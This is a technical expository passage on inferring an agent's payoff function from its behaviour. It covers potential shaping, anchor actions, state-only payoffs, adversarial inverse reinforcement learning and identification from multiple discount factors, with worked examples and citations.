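But behaviour alone fixes only the ratio α/β. When the final costates are zero, doubling both costs doubles both costates at every moment and leaves the best κ unchanged. Schnyder and colleagues use this freedom to set the distancing cost to 1 by choosing the unit of payoff. They also count the costs of infections still under way at t_f, which makes the final value of λ_i −α. This value doubles along with α, so the best κ is still unchanged.

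The network could recover β = 1 itself, not just a ratio, because it received costates already in units of payoff. Molina and colleagues report that the final costates in their simulation were s_f and i_f, the final shares of susceptible and infected people. These values do not double when the costs double, so in principle behaviour could reveal the payoff's scale. But they are less than 1, while the infection costs are at least 100. They change the difference between the costates by less than 0.1%, which is too small an effect to measure the scale from.

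A payment of known size would make it possible to recover β. The 2022 model by Schnyder and colleagues includes a government payment ε for each unit of activity. For given costates and a given state of the epidemic, this payment raises the best κ by ε/(2β), so ε and the rise in κ together determine β.

### When nobody can observe the costates

Molina and colleagues acknowledge that real data will never include costates. They propose treating the costates' boundary values as extra unknowns, calculating the rest from the equations, and training only on the observed course of the epidemic. An observer who knew that the payoff had the form −αψ_i − β(κ − κ*)² could find α/β this way. But their network does not assume this form, and without that assumption the payoff is again much more ambiguous.

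To derive it, take a function G(t,ψ) that depends on the individual's own state, which the argument from physics excluded. Along any path that obeys the epidemic's equations, dψ/dt equals F, so the rate of change of G is

dG/dt = ∂G/∂t + (∂G/∂ψ)·F.

The right-hand side contains no dψ/dt, so it can be part of a payoff. Add it to r, and subtract ∂G/∂ψ from the costates:

r' = r + ∂G/∂t + (∂G/∂ψ)·F and λ' = λ − ∂G/∂ψ.

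The best κ depends on how r' + λ'·F varies with κ. The two (∂G/∂ψ)·F terms in this sum cancel, leaving r + λ·F + ∂G/∂t. Since ∂G/∂t does not depend on κ, the best κ does not change. The new costates also satisfy the costate equation for the new payoff, because the extra terms in that equation add up to the rate of change of −∂G/∂ψ.

Only the final time remains to be checked. The added payoff sums to G at the end minus G at the start, and the individual can influence the final state. If G has the same value for every final state at t_f, all plans gain the same amount from the added payoff and the final costates do not change, so the two payoff functions lead to identical behaviour.

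The original conclusion was narrower because the argument held the costates fixed. If the costates can shift by ∂G/∂ψ, the new Lagrangian is exactly the old one plus dG/dt, even when G depends on ψ. An observer who knew the costates would see this shift and could rule out any G that depends on ψ.

This is potential shaping in continuous time, with G as the potential and no discounting. In tasks with a fixed number of steps, the corresponding condition is that the potential is zero after the last step, as in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorem for softmax agents. Control engineers use the same freedom to solve problems. *Some Insights on Synthesizing Optimal Linear Quadratic Controller Using Krotov's Sufficiency Conditions* (2018) explains that any smooth function of state and time leads to an equivalent version of a control problem, and chooses the function to make the new version easy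 to solve.

In the epidemic, a suitable G can move the cost of an illness to the moment of infection. Let G = g(t)ψ_i, with g(t) = −α(1 − exp(t − t_f)). This is zero at t_f for every value of ψ_i, as required. Working out the added terms gives

r' = −α(1 − exp(t − t_f)) κψ_s i − β(κ − κ*)².

The product κψ_s i is the rate at which the individual becomes infected. A person with this payoff loses about α on catching the disease and nothing while ill. The loss is smaller just before t_f, because the original payoff counts only the part of an illness that falls before then. A person with the original payoff instead suffers losses throughout the illness. Both take the same precautions at every moment. If a new drug halved the length of the illness, the person with the original payoff would take more risks, while the other would be as careful as before.

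The infection cost in r' is multiplied by κ, so it now appears directly in the condition for the best κ. Whether a cost couples directly to the control therefore depends on which of several equivalent payoff functions the observer chooses, and the observer cannot tell from behaviour which one is right.

The network's payoff could not depend on time directly, but this would not have excluded r'. The share of susceptible people falls throughout the epidemic, so each value corresponds to a single time. Training on the course of the epidemic alone could therefore produce r, r' or many other functions, depending on the network's starting values and the training method.

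### Other inverse games

Researchers have since studied the same problem in many other games played over time. In a differential game, several players continuously control a shared state. Most results concern linear-quadratic games, in which the state follows linear dynamics and each player minimises a quadratic cost. A player's costate is then a matrix P multiplied by the state, so an observer who cannot see the costates can treat P as an unknown.

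*Inverse Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games* (2025) uses this approach. Its method first recovers each player's control rule from noisy observations. It then looks for costs that satisfy the equations connecting P, the costs and all the players' control rules.

More than one cost can generally explain the same behaviour. *Solution Sets for Inverse Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Descriptor Differential Games* (2026) describes the set of such costs for systems whose variables must also satisfy algebraic constraints. Any positive multiple of a solution is also a solution, as with α and β in the epidemic. The paper also gives a test for whether any cost of the assumed form explains the players' rules. The test minimises a measure of the error in the equations, and a minimum of zero means that such a cost exists.

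*Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (2026) finds all the cost functions that make the observed rules an equilibrium when the size of the random disturbances depends on the state and on the players' actions. There may be other equilibria under the same cost functions, so even an observer who picked the true ones could predict the wrong behaviour by calculating an equilibrium that the players do not use.

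An observer of a mean-field game may see only the population, not the rule any individual follows. *Inverse Problems for Costs and Controls in LQG MFGs* (2026) assumes the observer sees how the population's mean and covariance change over time. It gives conditions under which these data determine the control rule for the observed starting conditions, and examines what more the observer needs to determine it for all starting conditions. The observer can look for costs consistent with the rule only after determining it.

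A sufficiently restrictive model can still have a unique answer. In *Inverse Learning of the Altruism and Cost Level* (2026), the equilibrium policy determines both unknowns, a single cost level and a single level of altruism. The paper suggests that this uniqueness is probably due to the structure it assumes, and leaves the general case open. Similarly, behaviour in the epidemic model determines α when β and the form of the payoff are given, but not when the payoff is unrestricted.

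Mathematicians have also proved uniqueness for much less restricted costs, but from different data. *Inverse problems for mean field games* (Liu, Mou and Zhang, 2022) shows that an observer who knows players' total cost can recover either the running cost, which they incur along the way, or the terminal cost, which they incur at the end. Total cost gives information about the value function that behaviour does not provide.

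Even these data are not always enough. Liu, Lo and Zhang (2025), in *Inverse Problems for Mean Field Games*, construct two running costs for players who move along a line between time 0 and time T. With either cost, the expected total cost is zero from every starting position, so an observer who knows only that total cannot tell the two running costs apart. The value functions are x t(t − T) and 2x t(t − T), where x is the player's position. In this model, a player's best velocity is minus the slope of the value function in x, which is t(T − t) in the first case and 2t(T − t) in the second. An observer who watched the players would therefore see one group moving twice as fast as the other. Total costs and behaviour can each reveal differences that the other does not.

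The book excludes such examples by assuming that the running cost is zero wherever the population density is zero. *Decoding a mean field game by the Cauchy data* (2024) requires a similar condition when the observer measures the value function and the population only at the boundary of a region. These measurements cannot reveal the part of the running cost that does not depend on the population.

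The more recent *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (2026) uses a model without costates, because nobody in it looks ahead. It assumes that people switch between two behaviours, and that the one with the higher current payoff spreads. The change in the share of people who choose each behaviour depends on four payoff gaps, each the difference between the two behaviours' payoffs in a given situation. The method therefore estimates only these gaps, not the payoffs themselves, by fitting the model to daily infection numbers.

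## Assumptions that single out one payoff

To recover a single payoff function, an observer must add an assumption to the observed behaviour. In an environment with n states, a softmax agent's policy leaves n numbers undetermined, one value v(s) for each state, and the assumption must fix them. Some assumptions are incompatible with certain policies, so an observer can rule them out by seeing one of those policies. Others fit every policy, so the observer can judge them only from other knowledge about the agent.

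### Anchor actions

Economists usually assume they know the payoff of one action, called the anchor, in each state. The anchor is often doing nothing or leaving, with a payoff of zero. This assumption supplies exactly the n numbers needed. Kang sets out the calculation in three steps, following Magnac and Thesmar. Let a₀ be the anchor, with a payoff of zero, and let λ = 1.

1. Choice frequencies give the differences between action values: Q(s,a) − Q(s,a₀) = log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s).
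2. By the softmax formula, Q(s,a₀) = V(s) + log π(a₀|s). Because the anchor's payoff is zero, Q(s,a₀) is also γE[V(s')], where the average runs over the states the anchor leads to. Together these give V(s) = −log π(a₀|s) + γE[V(s')]. Only V is unknown in this equation, and it has exactly one solution because γ is below 1.
3. V gives Q(s,a₀), step 1 then gives every other Q, and the payoffs are r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')].

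Suppose the softmax agent in the two rooms receives 2 for staying in A, but the observer wrongly sets the payoff for staying to zero in both rooms. Staying leads back to the same room, so step 2 becomes V(s) = −log π(stay|s)/(1 − 0.5), which gives V(A) ≈ 0.11 and V(B) ≈ 2.41. Step 3 then gives payoffs of −4 for leaving A and 2 for leaving B.

These numbers follow from the value of staying in A forever, which is really 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4. An agent that leaves A gives up this 4, and an agent that moves from B to A gains the same 4 one step later, which is worth 2 today. Under the assumption, the payoff from being in A appears instead as a cost of leaving and a bonus for arriving.

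| Room | Action | True payoff | If "stay" is zero | If "move" is zero | If the average is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.25 |
| A | move | 0 | −4 | 0 | −1.25 |
| B | stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| B | move | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 |

All four payoff functions make the agent stay in A 95% of the time and move from B 70% of the time. Setting "move" to zero recovers the true payoffs because the true payoff of moving is zero in both rooms.

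An error in the anchor's assumed payoff is harmless if it is the same in every state. If the anchor's true payoff were 3 everywhere and the observer assumed zero, every inferred payoff would be 3 too low, but the differences between them would be correct. The observer therefore needs to know only how the anchor's payoff differs between states. Kang's example is a bus company that decides when to replace an engine, with replacement as the anchor. If a new engine costs the same whatever the condition of the old one, the observer does not need to know the price. But if the company can sell old engines, and worn ones fetch less, the anchor's payoff varies with the state and the observer must know by how much.

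Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, since a model with an anchor can still represent any observed policy. Rawat and Rust warn that it is "far from innocuous", because a model with a wrong anchor fits the data perfectly but gives the wrong payoffs, which can lead to wrong predictions when conditions change. The two statements are compatible. Every anchor fits the behaviour observed in one environment, so that behaviour can never reveal that an anchor is wrong.

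The setting must therefore justify the choice of anchor. *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content* (Lee, Sudhir and Wang, 2026) studies readers of serialised fiction, who decide before each episode whether to pay for access, wait for it, or give up on the story. Giving up is the anchor. As Rawat and Rust explain, the model gives it a payoff of zero and assumes that nothing of value to the reader follows it.

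Because exit is worth zero, the softmax formula gives the value before each episode as V(s) = −log π(exit|s). Suppose 10% of readers exit before one episode and 20% before the next, with γ = 0.9. The two values are then 2.30 and 1.61. Reading the first episode has an immediate payoff of 2.30 + log 0.9 − 0.9 × 1.61 ≈ 0.75, and the rest of its value comes from the episodes that follow.

The study used neural networks to estimate payoffs from the text of the chapters and then simulated different pricing policies. It found that a platform earns more if it charges for the most engaging episodes and leaves weaker ones free, so that readers continue past them. According to Rawat and Rust, a model fitted to the control group of a field experiment also accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. That supports the model as a whole, although some predictions are the same whichever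 anchor the observer picks.

The anchor would be wrong here if the value of the alternatives to reading changed during the story. If leaving is worth the same amount K before every episode, the inferred payoff of reading each episode is too low by (1−γ)K, which is harmless because the differences between episodes stay the same. But if a rival serial starts halfway through the story, the inferred payoffs of the episodes at that point will be too low, because the model will attribute readers' leaving to those episodes when they actually left for something better.

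Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the anchor. Their observer knows the average payoff in each state under some reference policy ν:

Σ ν(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s), where the sum runs over the actions a.

If ν always takes the same action in a given state, that action is an anchor. If ν takes all actions equally often and g is zero, the payoffs in each state add up to zero, as in the last column of the table. The paper proves that exactly one payoff function consistent with the behaviour satisfies the condition, and gives a formula for it:

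r(s,a) = g(s) + q(s,a) − Σ ν(a'|s) q(s,a').

Here q(s,a) is the total payoff from taking a in s and following ν afterwards, when each action pays log π(a|s) − g(s).

The general version is useful when the observer has some direct measurements of payoffs. Suppose a hospital once assigned treatments at random and recorded how doctors rated the outcomes. Then g could be the average rating for each type of patient and ν the random assignment, even if the payoff of each individual treatment were unknown. Without such measurements, setting the average to zero is as arbitrary as setting "stay" to zero.

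### Payoffs that depend only on the state

Another common assumption, which Ng and Russell made, is that the payoff R(s) depends only on the state. It then drops out when the observer compares two actions:

λ log( π(a|s) / π(a'|s) ) = γ( E[v(s')|s,a] − E[v(s')|s,a'] ).

With n states and k actions, this gives n(k − 1) equations for the n unknown values v(s). Cao and colleagues prove that a payoff of this kind can explain the policy if and only if the equations have a solution. The equations often have no solution, so this assumption, unlike an anchor, can be refuted.

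The assumption fails for the agent with a payoff for staying in A. Its choices in A require 2.85 = 0.5(v(A) − v(B)), a gap of 5.7 between v(A) and v(B), while its choices in B require 0.85 = 0.5(v(A) − v(B)), a gap of 1.7. The agent with a payoff for being in A has log odds of 1 in both rooms, so both equations give a gap of 2. When the equations conflict, Cao and colleagues suggest using the values that come closest to solving them. In a sense, these values make the inferred payoff depend on actions as little as possible.

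A solution need not be unique. Let T(a) be the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent takes action a in every state, and let a₀ be any fixed action. The payoff is identified up to a constant if and only if constant functions are the only functions v that satisfy

(T(a) − T(a₀))v = 0 for every action a.

This is Cao and colleagues' kernel condition, named after the kernel of a matrix, the set of vectors it maps to zero. A function that satisfies the equation has the same expected value at the next step whatever the agent does, so adding it to the agent's value function would not change the agent's choices. In the two rooms, one action leads to A and the other to B, so v(A) must equal v(B) and the condition holds.

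In a deterministic environment, the observer can check the condition by looking at which states the agent can reach in one step from each state. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. The payoff is identified up to a constant if and only if all states are linked. The same test works in a random environment if each state offers at least as many actions with independent effects as it has possible next states.

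Suppose a person alternates between daytime and night-time states, choosing each evening where to spend the night and each morning where to spend the day. No daytime state is linked to a night-time state. With γ = 0.5, adding 1 to the payoff of every daytime state and subtracting 2 from the payoff of every night-time state doesn't change the person's choices, because each gain of 1 is followed by a loss of 2, which is discounted to 1. The person's choices can reveal which places they prefer by day and which by night, but not whether they prefer days to nights.

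Randomness in the environment can make a payoff function harder to infer from behaviour. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) describes an environment in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. One state has a payoff 10 higher than the others, but the agent cannot steer towards it, so it chooses its actions uniformly at random, just as it would if every state had the same payoff.

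A false assumption can also pass the test. Suppose an agent gains 1 from any action that takes it to A or keeps it there, with γ = 0.5. It goes to A 73% of the time from either room, just like an agent that gains 2 for being in A. An observer who assumes a state-only payoff will find one that fits the behaviour exactly but is not the agent's actual payoff.

### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

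Fu, Luo and Levine introduced the best-known method based on state-only payoffs in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They wanted a payoff function that would still be useful after the environment changed. Rawat and Rust point out that the payoff in generative adversarial imitation learning reflects how often the expert visits each state. Those frequencies depend on the environment, so this payoff mixes what the expert wants with how its environment works.

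Fu and colleagues gave the discriminator a formula with separate parts. For a transition from s to s', it computes a score

f(s,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s),

where g is meant to become the payoff and h the value function. Both are neural networks. The discriminator's estimate that the transition came from the expert is

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), where π is the learner's current policy.

The policy appears in the formula because a transition is weak evidence of the expert if the learner would often have produced it anyway.

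Training alternates between two steps. The first adjusts g and h so that the discriminator can better tell the expert's transitions from the learner's. The second improves the learner's policy, using log D − log(1−D) as the payoff. This payoff equals f − log π(a|s), so the learner maximises the score f plus a bonus for randomness, as a softmax agent does.

If training succeeds completely, the learner behaves like the expert and the discriminator can only guess, so D = 1/2 everywhere and f equals the logarithm of the expert's policy. Suppose the environment is deterministic and the expert's payoff is R(s). With λ = 1, the log-policy is R(s) + γV(s') − V(s), so

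g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) = R(s) + γV(s') − V(s).

Let Δ = h − V. For a given s, only the terms for s' in this equation can vary, so Δ must be the same at all states the agent can reach from s in one step. If all states are linked, Δ is a constant c everywhere and g(s) = R(s) + (1−γ)c, so the network g equals the payoff up to a constant.

The best-known experiment used a simulated four-legged robot, the ant. Fu and colleagues learned payoffs from demonstrations by an intact ant, then disabled two of its legs. Rawat and Rust report that the ant trained by generative adversarial imitation failed completely, whereas the one trained on the payoff from the new method developed a crawling gait. A payoff for where the ant gets to is still useful when the ant can no longer walk as it did in the demonstrations, while a record of its old gait is of little use. The experiment tested whether the learned payoff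 was useful after one particular change, which is a weaker requirement than identifying the payoff.

Later work narrowed the guarantee. Cao and colleagues found that the original theorem did not state precisely what the agent's actions must be able to do, and that it fails under some readings. The kernel condition is their replacement. Kang shows that the guarantee also depends on each of the following:

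- If g may depend on the action, any function h fits, because g can absorb the difference. All of potential shaping is then possible again.
- In a random environment, the score depends on which next state happens to occur, but the expert's log-policy does not, so the two may never match. A 2024 method by Zhan and colleagues replaces h(s') with its average over next states. This removes the mismatch, but recovering the payoff still requires the kernel condition.
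- If some states are not linked, g can be wrong by different amounts in different groups of states.
- If training stops before the learner matches the expert, the score partly reflects the learner's own policy.

The first restriction, that the payoff depends only on the state, matters most in economics, where an action such as buying something usually has its own cost. Instead of assuming this, Lee and colleagues therefore used the adversarial method with exit as an anchor. Rawat and Rust also mention a 2023 application to taxi routes in Shanghai. They attribute its success to the road network, where a turn leads to a predictable place, and to its aim of reproducing the observed routes.

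Some users of the method now make weaker claims about what it learns. *Understanding electricity consumption behaviour through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to households, whose only action in the model is to change their consumption from one time step to the next. The paper treats the learned score as a compact description of consumption, not a direct measure of household preferences. This reading is safer because a fully trained score is just the log-policy, which exists for any behaviour.

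### Payoffs that stay the same until a known deadline

If a task ends after a fixed number of steps, an agent's behaviour changes as the end approaches. A softmax agent's choices on the last step depend only on immediate payoffs, while its earlier choices also depend on future payoffs. If the payoff function is the same at every step, the observer can compare the last choices with earlier ones to separate immediate from future payoffs.

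Suppose the agent with a payoff of 2 for staying in A acts for only two steps, with λ = 1, γ = 0.5 and no payoff afterwards.

| Step | Stays in A | Moves from B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 94% | 67% |
| Last | 88% | 50% |

The last row shows that staying in A has a payoff 2 higher than leaving it, and that the two actions in B have equal payoffs. On the first step, the log odds of moving from B are 0.72. Immediate payoffs contribute nothing to this, so being in A on the last step must be worth 0.72/0.5 ≈ 1.43 more than being in B. If leaving A has payoff x and each action in B has payoff y, the smoothed maximum makes the last step worth x + 2.13 in A and y + 0.69 in B. The difference is 1.43 only if x = y. The observer now knows all four payoffs up to a constant, without an anchor.

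Kim and colleagues call a model weakly identifiable if behaviour determines the total payoff of every path from a given start, up to a constant, and strongly identifiable if behaviour determines the payoff of each action in each state, up to a constant. They prove that softmax models with deterministic transitions and a single starting state are always weakly identifiable. The probability of a path in such a model is proportional to the exponential of its total payoff, so an observer can calculate the differences between totals from how often the agent takes each path.

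Working out individual payoffs from totals is like working out the prices of items from several shopping bills, which is possible if the bills contain sufficiently different combinations of items. Rawat and Rust report that Kim and colleagues' final condition requires the environment to be coverable and aperiodic. Coverable means that there is some number of steps after which the agent could be taking any action in any state. Aperiodic means that no whole number above 1 divides the length of every loop.

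Cao and colleagues extended the result to random environments and to tasks with a known payoff for the final state. They count the expected visits to each state, giving later visits less weight. Different sequences of actions must produce enough independent combinations of these counts to solve for one unknown per state.

Their example has three states, here called 1, 2 and 3. From 1 the agent can go to 2 or 3, from 2 it must go to 1, and from 3 it must go to 2. For simplicity, we assume that payoffs depend only on the state and are not discounted. Three of the possible seven-step paths are enough.

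| Path | Visits to 1 | Visits to 2 | Visits to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2, 1, 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The second path visits 2 once more than the first and visits 3 once less, so their totals differ by the payoff in 2 minus the payoff in 3. Comparing the third path with the second gives the payoff in 1 minus the payoff in 3. The length of seven comes from a general bound based on the lengths of the two loops, 2 and 3. In this environment, five steps would be enough.

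If state 3 led to state 1 instead of state 2, every loop would have length 2. Every seven-step path would then visit state 1 exactly four times, and the observer could never compare state 1's payoff with those of the other states.

The assumption of a constant payoff is testable, since most policies that change over time do not fit any constant payoff function. But behaviour may not reveal a wrong assumption about the payoff at the end. Suppose the agent values ending up in A at 2, perhaps because it will live there afterwards, but the observer assumes that nothing after the deadline matters. With γ = 0.5, the observer will infer payoffs of 1 for staying in A, −2 for leaving it, 0 for staying in B and 1 for moving to A. These payoffs fit the agent's behaviour perfectly, however many steps the task has.

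In general, an observer who overlooks a final payoff G(s) infers r(s,a) + γE[G(s')] − G(s), which is potential shaping with G as the potential. So a deadline, like an anchor, still requires outside knowledge. The observer must know how the final payoff differs between states.

### Features, priors and rules for breaking ties

If the payoff really is a weighted sum of known features, such as travel time and tolls, assuming so adds information about the agent. A model with only two weights can also fail to fit thousands of choice frequencies, so the observer can sometimes detect a bad list of features.

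The protection is limited. If drivers dislike hills and the list leaves them out, a model may fit fairly well by giving extra weight to a listed feature common on hilly roads. Behaviour also cannot identify the weights of some features. One example is progress towards the destination, which is a shaping term. Without discounting, every route from the same start covers the same total progress, so a driver who enjoys each kilometre of progress chooses the same routes as one who does not.

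Ng and Russell's maximum-margin rule, which chooses the payoff function with the widest margin, only selects among payoff functions that explain the behaviour equally well. Ratliff and colleagues refined it in 2006 by requiring a larger margin over policies that differ more from the expert's. Ziebart and colleagues objected in 2010 that such methods assume the demonstrated behaviour is clearly better than the alternatives, although real demonstrations are noisy and the features always miss something that mattered to the expert.

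Their alternative, maximum causal entropy, selects the most random policy whose discounted feature totals match the expert's. If the expert's trips average 20 minutes and 3 dollars, for example, so must the policy's. The solution is a softmax policy. Its feature weights are the Lagrange multipliers of the matching conditions, which measure how much each condition limits the policy's randomness. Fitting the weights by maximum likelihood gives the same answer. An earlier version of the method, from 2008, correctly predicted nearly 80% of Pittsburgh taxi drivers' routes in data held back for testing.

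The entropy principle thus selects a policy by assuming that the agent is softmax. This assumption is informative if true, but it does not choose among payoff functions that lead to the same softmax policy. The discounted visits must balance, since the agent can leave a state only as often as it starts there or arrives. If the features include a separate indicator for every action in every state, these n balance equations make n of the matching conditions redundant, so n combinations of weights stay free, which are the same n numbers as before.

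Bayesian methods start from a prior, a probability distribution over payoff functions, and update it with the observed behaviour. Observationally equivalent payoff functions give the data the same probability, so updating never changes the ratio of their probabilities. If one is three times as probable as another under the prior, it stays so after any number of observations.

In the two rooms, suppose the four payoffs have independent normal priors with mean zero and equal variance. Given an unlimited record of the agent with a payoff for staying in A, the most probable payoff function is the consistent one with the smallest sum of squares. It assigns 1.4 to staying in A, −0.8 to leaving it, −0.4 to staying in B and −0.2 to moving to A. The true payoffs of 2, 0, 0 and 0 fit the record equally well but are less probable under the prior. The full posterior distribution remains spread over all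 the consistent payoff functions, but a single best estimate does not show this spread.

A prior adds information if it is based on evidence that the agent's behaviour lacks, such as surveys or the measured payoffs of similar agents. One chosen for convenience is just a tie-breaking rule. Some tie-breaking rules are also equivalent to priors. Rawat and Rust note that Ramachandran and Amir showed in 2007 that Ng and Russell's maximum-margin method gives the most probable payoff function under a Laplacian prior, which has a sharp peak at zero. An observer who uses this method implicitly assumes that most payoffs are zero.

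## Observing the same payoff under different conditions

An observer who cannot justify an anchor or a state-only payoff can instead watch the agent under different conditions, such as another discount factor or another transition rule. A wrong payoff function that fits the agent's behaviour under one condition will often not fit it under another.

### A less patient agent

The original payoff function for the two rooms gives 2 for staying in A. Shaping it with Φ(B) = 10 produces a second payoff function. Agents with these two functions behave identically when γ = 0.5. The table shows what happens when γ = 0.1.

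| Room | Action | Original payoff | Q with γ = 0.1 | Shaped payoff | Q with γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 2 | 2.22 | 2 | 2.44 |
| A | move | 0 | 0.02 | 5 | 4.44 |
| B | stay | 0 | 0.02 | −5 | −5.56 |
| B | move | 0 | 0.22 | −10 | −9.56 |

The agent with the original payoffs still stays in A and leaves B. The agent with the shaped payoffs leaves A and then stays in B. It gains 5 by leaving, and its later losses of 5 per step now total only 0.56 after discounting, compared with 5 when γ = 0.5. An observer who sees the less patient agent stay in A can therefore rule out the shaped payoffs.

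Shaping terms contain the discount factor γ, so they cancel only for an agent that uses the same γ. An agent with a different factor γ' behaves as if it had the original payoff plus (γ − γ')E[Φ(s')]. Here that adds a bonus of (0.5 − 0.1) × 10 = 4 to every action that leads to B, which is more than the 2 the agent could get by staying in A.

A smaller change in the discount factor might not have distinguished the two agents. With γ' = 0.45, the bonus is only 0.5, and both exactly optimal agents still stay in A and move from B, as they do with any discount factor above about 0.42. If the agents were softmax instead, their choice frequencies would differ with any discount factor other than 0.5.

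An experimenter can make an agent less patient by ending the task at random. If the task has an 80% chance of ending after every step, an agent with γ = 0.5 plans as though γ were 0.1. This works as long as ending the task is worth the same to the agent in every state.

Changing the transition rule can serve the same purpose. Suppose γ stays at 0.5, but the door between the rooms jams on half of all attempts. In B, the agent with the original payoffs keeps trying to leave. The agent with the shaped payoffs would lose 10 on every attempt, even failed ones, so it prefers to stay and lose 5 per step.

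### When two policies are enough

Cao and colleagues work out when two policies determine the payoff function of a softmax agent. Each policy alone is consistent with one payoff function for every possible value function. The true payoff function must be consistent with both policies, so

λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s')] = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s')],

where the subscripts refer to the two conditions. The observer knows everything in these equations except the value functions v₁ and v₂. With n states and k actions, there are nk equations and 2n unknowns.

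Whether the equations have a unique solution depends only on the two environments and discount factors. Cao and colleagues call a pair of conditions value-distinguishing if the equation

w₁(s) − γ₁E₁[w₁(s')] = w₂(s) − γ₂E₂[w₂(s')] for all s and a

holds only when w₁ or w₂ is constant, in which case the other is constant too. Each side is a shaping term that is harmless in one of the conditions. An error in the inferred payoff function can escape notice in both conditions only if it has both forms at once. Their theorem states that under value-distinguishing conditions, the payoff function consistent with both policies either does not exist or is identified up to a constant.

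The constant remains undetermined because it does not affect choices in any environment where the task never ends, so observing more environments of this kind cannot reveal it. To find it, the observer would need direct information about the agent's payoff or value in at least one state.

If the softmax agent in the two rooms has λ = 1 and a payoff of 2 for staying in A, the observer sees the following behaviour.

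| Discount factor | Stays in A | Log odds of staying in A | Moves from B | Log odds of moving from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94.5% | 2.85 | 70.1% | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 89.6% | 2.15 | 53.7% | 0.15 |

Let g be the difference in value between A and B when γ = 0.5, and h the same difference when γ = 0.1. Let y be the immediate payoff of moving from B minus that of staying there. The log odds in B give y + 0.5g = 0.85 and y + 0.1h = 0.15, so

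0.5g − 0.1h = 0.70.

A second equation comes from comparing staying in A with staying in B. The difference between these two payoffs is log(0.945/0.299) + 0.5g in the first condition and log(0.896/0.463) + 0.9h in the second. These must be equal, so

0.5g − 0.9h = −0.49.

The solution is g ≈ 1.70 and h ≈ 1.49, so y = 0, and the payoff for staying in A is 2 higher than the payoff for either leaving A or staying in B. The observer has recovered all four payoffs up to a constant, without an anchor.

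In Cao and colleagues' linear-quadratic model, two discount factors are always enough to identify the payoff's quadratic and linear coefficients, provided the agent's actions affect the state. The policy observed under one discount factor narrows the three quadratic coefficients to a line of possible values. The line's direction depends on the discount factor γ, so the lines from two discount factors can cross at only one point. The same argument then works for the linear coefficients.

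The three temperature controllers described earlier all corrected half of the error when γ was 0.5, but they behave differently when γ = 0. The one rewarded for a comfortable room and small adjustments does nothing, because the next temperature no longer counts. The one rewarded for following the rule still corrects half of the error. The one rewarded for errors and for correcting them now corrects two thirds.

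### A simulation with one and two discount factors

Cao and colleagues tested their theorem on a randomly generated environment with 10 states and 5 actions. They calculated a softmax agent's exact policy with γ = 0.95, then searched numerically from six random starting points for payoffs and values that reproduced it. Each search matched the choice probabilities with errors of around 10⁻⁴, but the inferred payoffs were wrong.

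They then added the policy of an agent with the same payoffs and γ = 0.25, and repeated the search from the same six starting points. The search now recovered the true payoffs up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors. The errors in the values were about a tenth as large as before. The fit to the policies was slightly worse, with errors on the order of 10⁻³, so a better fit to behaviour did not mean a better estimate of the payoffs.

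The simulation used exact policies and a known transition rule, so it shows what a second policy adds without sampling error, but not how much data an observer would need.

### The rank condition

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned Cao and colleagues' condition into one a computer can easily check. Let T₁(a) and T₂(a) be the matrices of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments, and I the identity matrix. For each action, place I − γ₁T₁(a) and I − γ₂T₂(a) side by side, then stack the results into one matrix. The payoff function is identified up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1.

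The rank is the number of independent equations. The matrix has 2n columns, one for each unknown value, and the required rank is 2n − 1 because the constant remains undetermined. For the two rooms with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.1, the rank is 3, as required. Each additional condition adds n columns, so three conditions require a rank of 3n − 1.

If only the discount factor differs, the test reduces to the kernel condition from the discussion of state-only payoffs, which requires that only constant functions of the state have the same expected value at the next step whatever the agent does. The condition fails for the person who must alternate between daytime and night-time places. Enjoying the daytime a little more would not change their choices at any level of patience, because nothing they do can make daytime come sooner.

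Rolland and colleagues checked the condition in several kinds of environment:

- In 100 randomly generated environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, which is exactly 2 × 18 − 1.
- On a grid of 100 squares, each move had some probability of sending the agent to a random neighbouring square instead. Changing this probability from 40% to 20% was enough to identify the payoffs, and so was changing only the discount factor.
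- In a model of a firm that decides how much to invest, the rank was 552, far below the required 799.

Random environments pass easily because nothing in them is related to anything else. The firm is more like a real application, and its state consists of its capital and its productivity, with 20 possible levels of each. Productivity is exogenous, and Rolland and colleagues prove that when part of the state is exogenous, no number of environments can identify the payoff function, even if the exogenous part behaves differently in each. In the two rooms with rain, for example, moving the agent to a drier climate without giving it a choice would not show whether it minds the rain.

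Observing the firm's policies in two environments leaves 248 numbers in its payoff function free, compared with 400 for a single policy. Exogenous productivity accounts for only 20 of the 248. The two environments differed only in how volatile productivity was, so capital responded to investment in the same way in both. Adding a shaping term whose potential depends only on capital therefore leaves the firm's policy unchanged in both.

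Assumptions about the payoff can help identify it when the environments alone do not. Rolland and colleagues assumed that the firm's payoff was a weighted sum of three known features: output, remaining capital and investment. Under that assumption, the two policies determined all three weights exactly. They left no freedom even to add a constant to the payoff, because no weighted sum of these features is constant.

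### Conditions that are too similar

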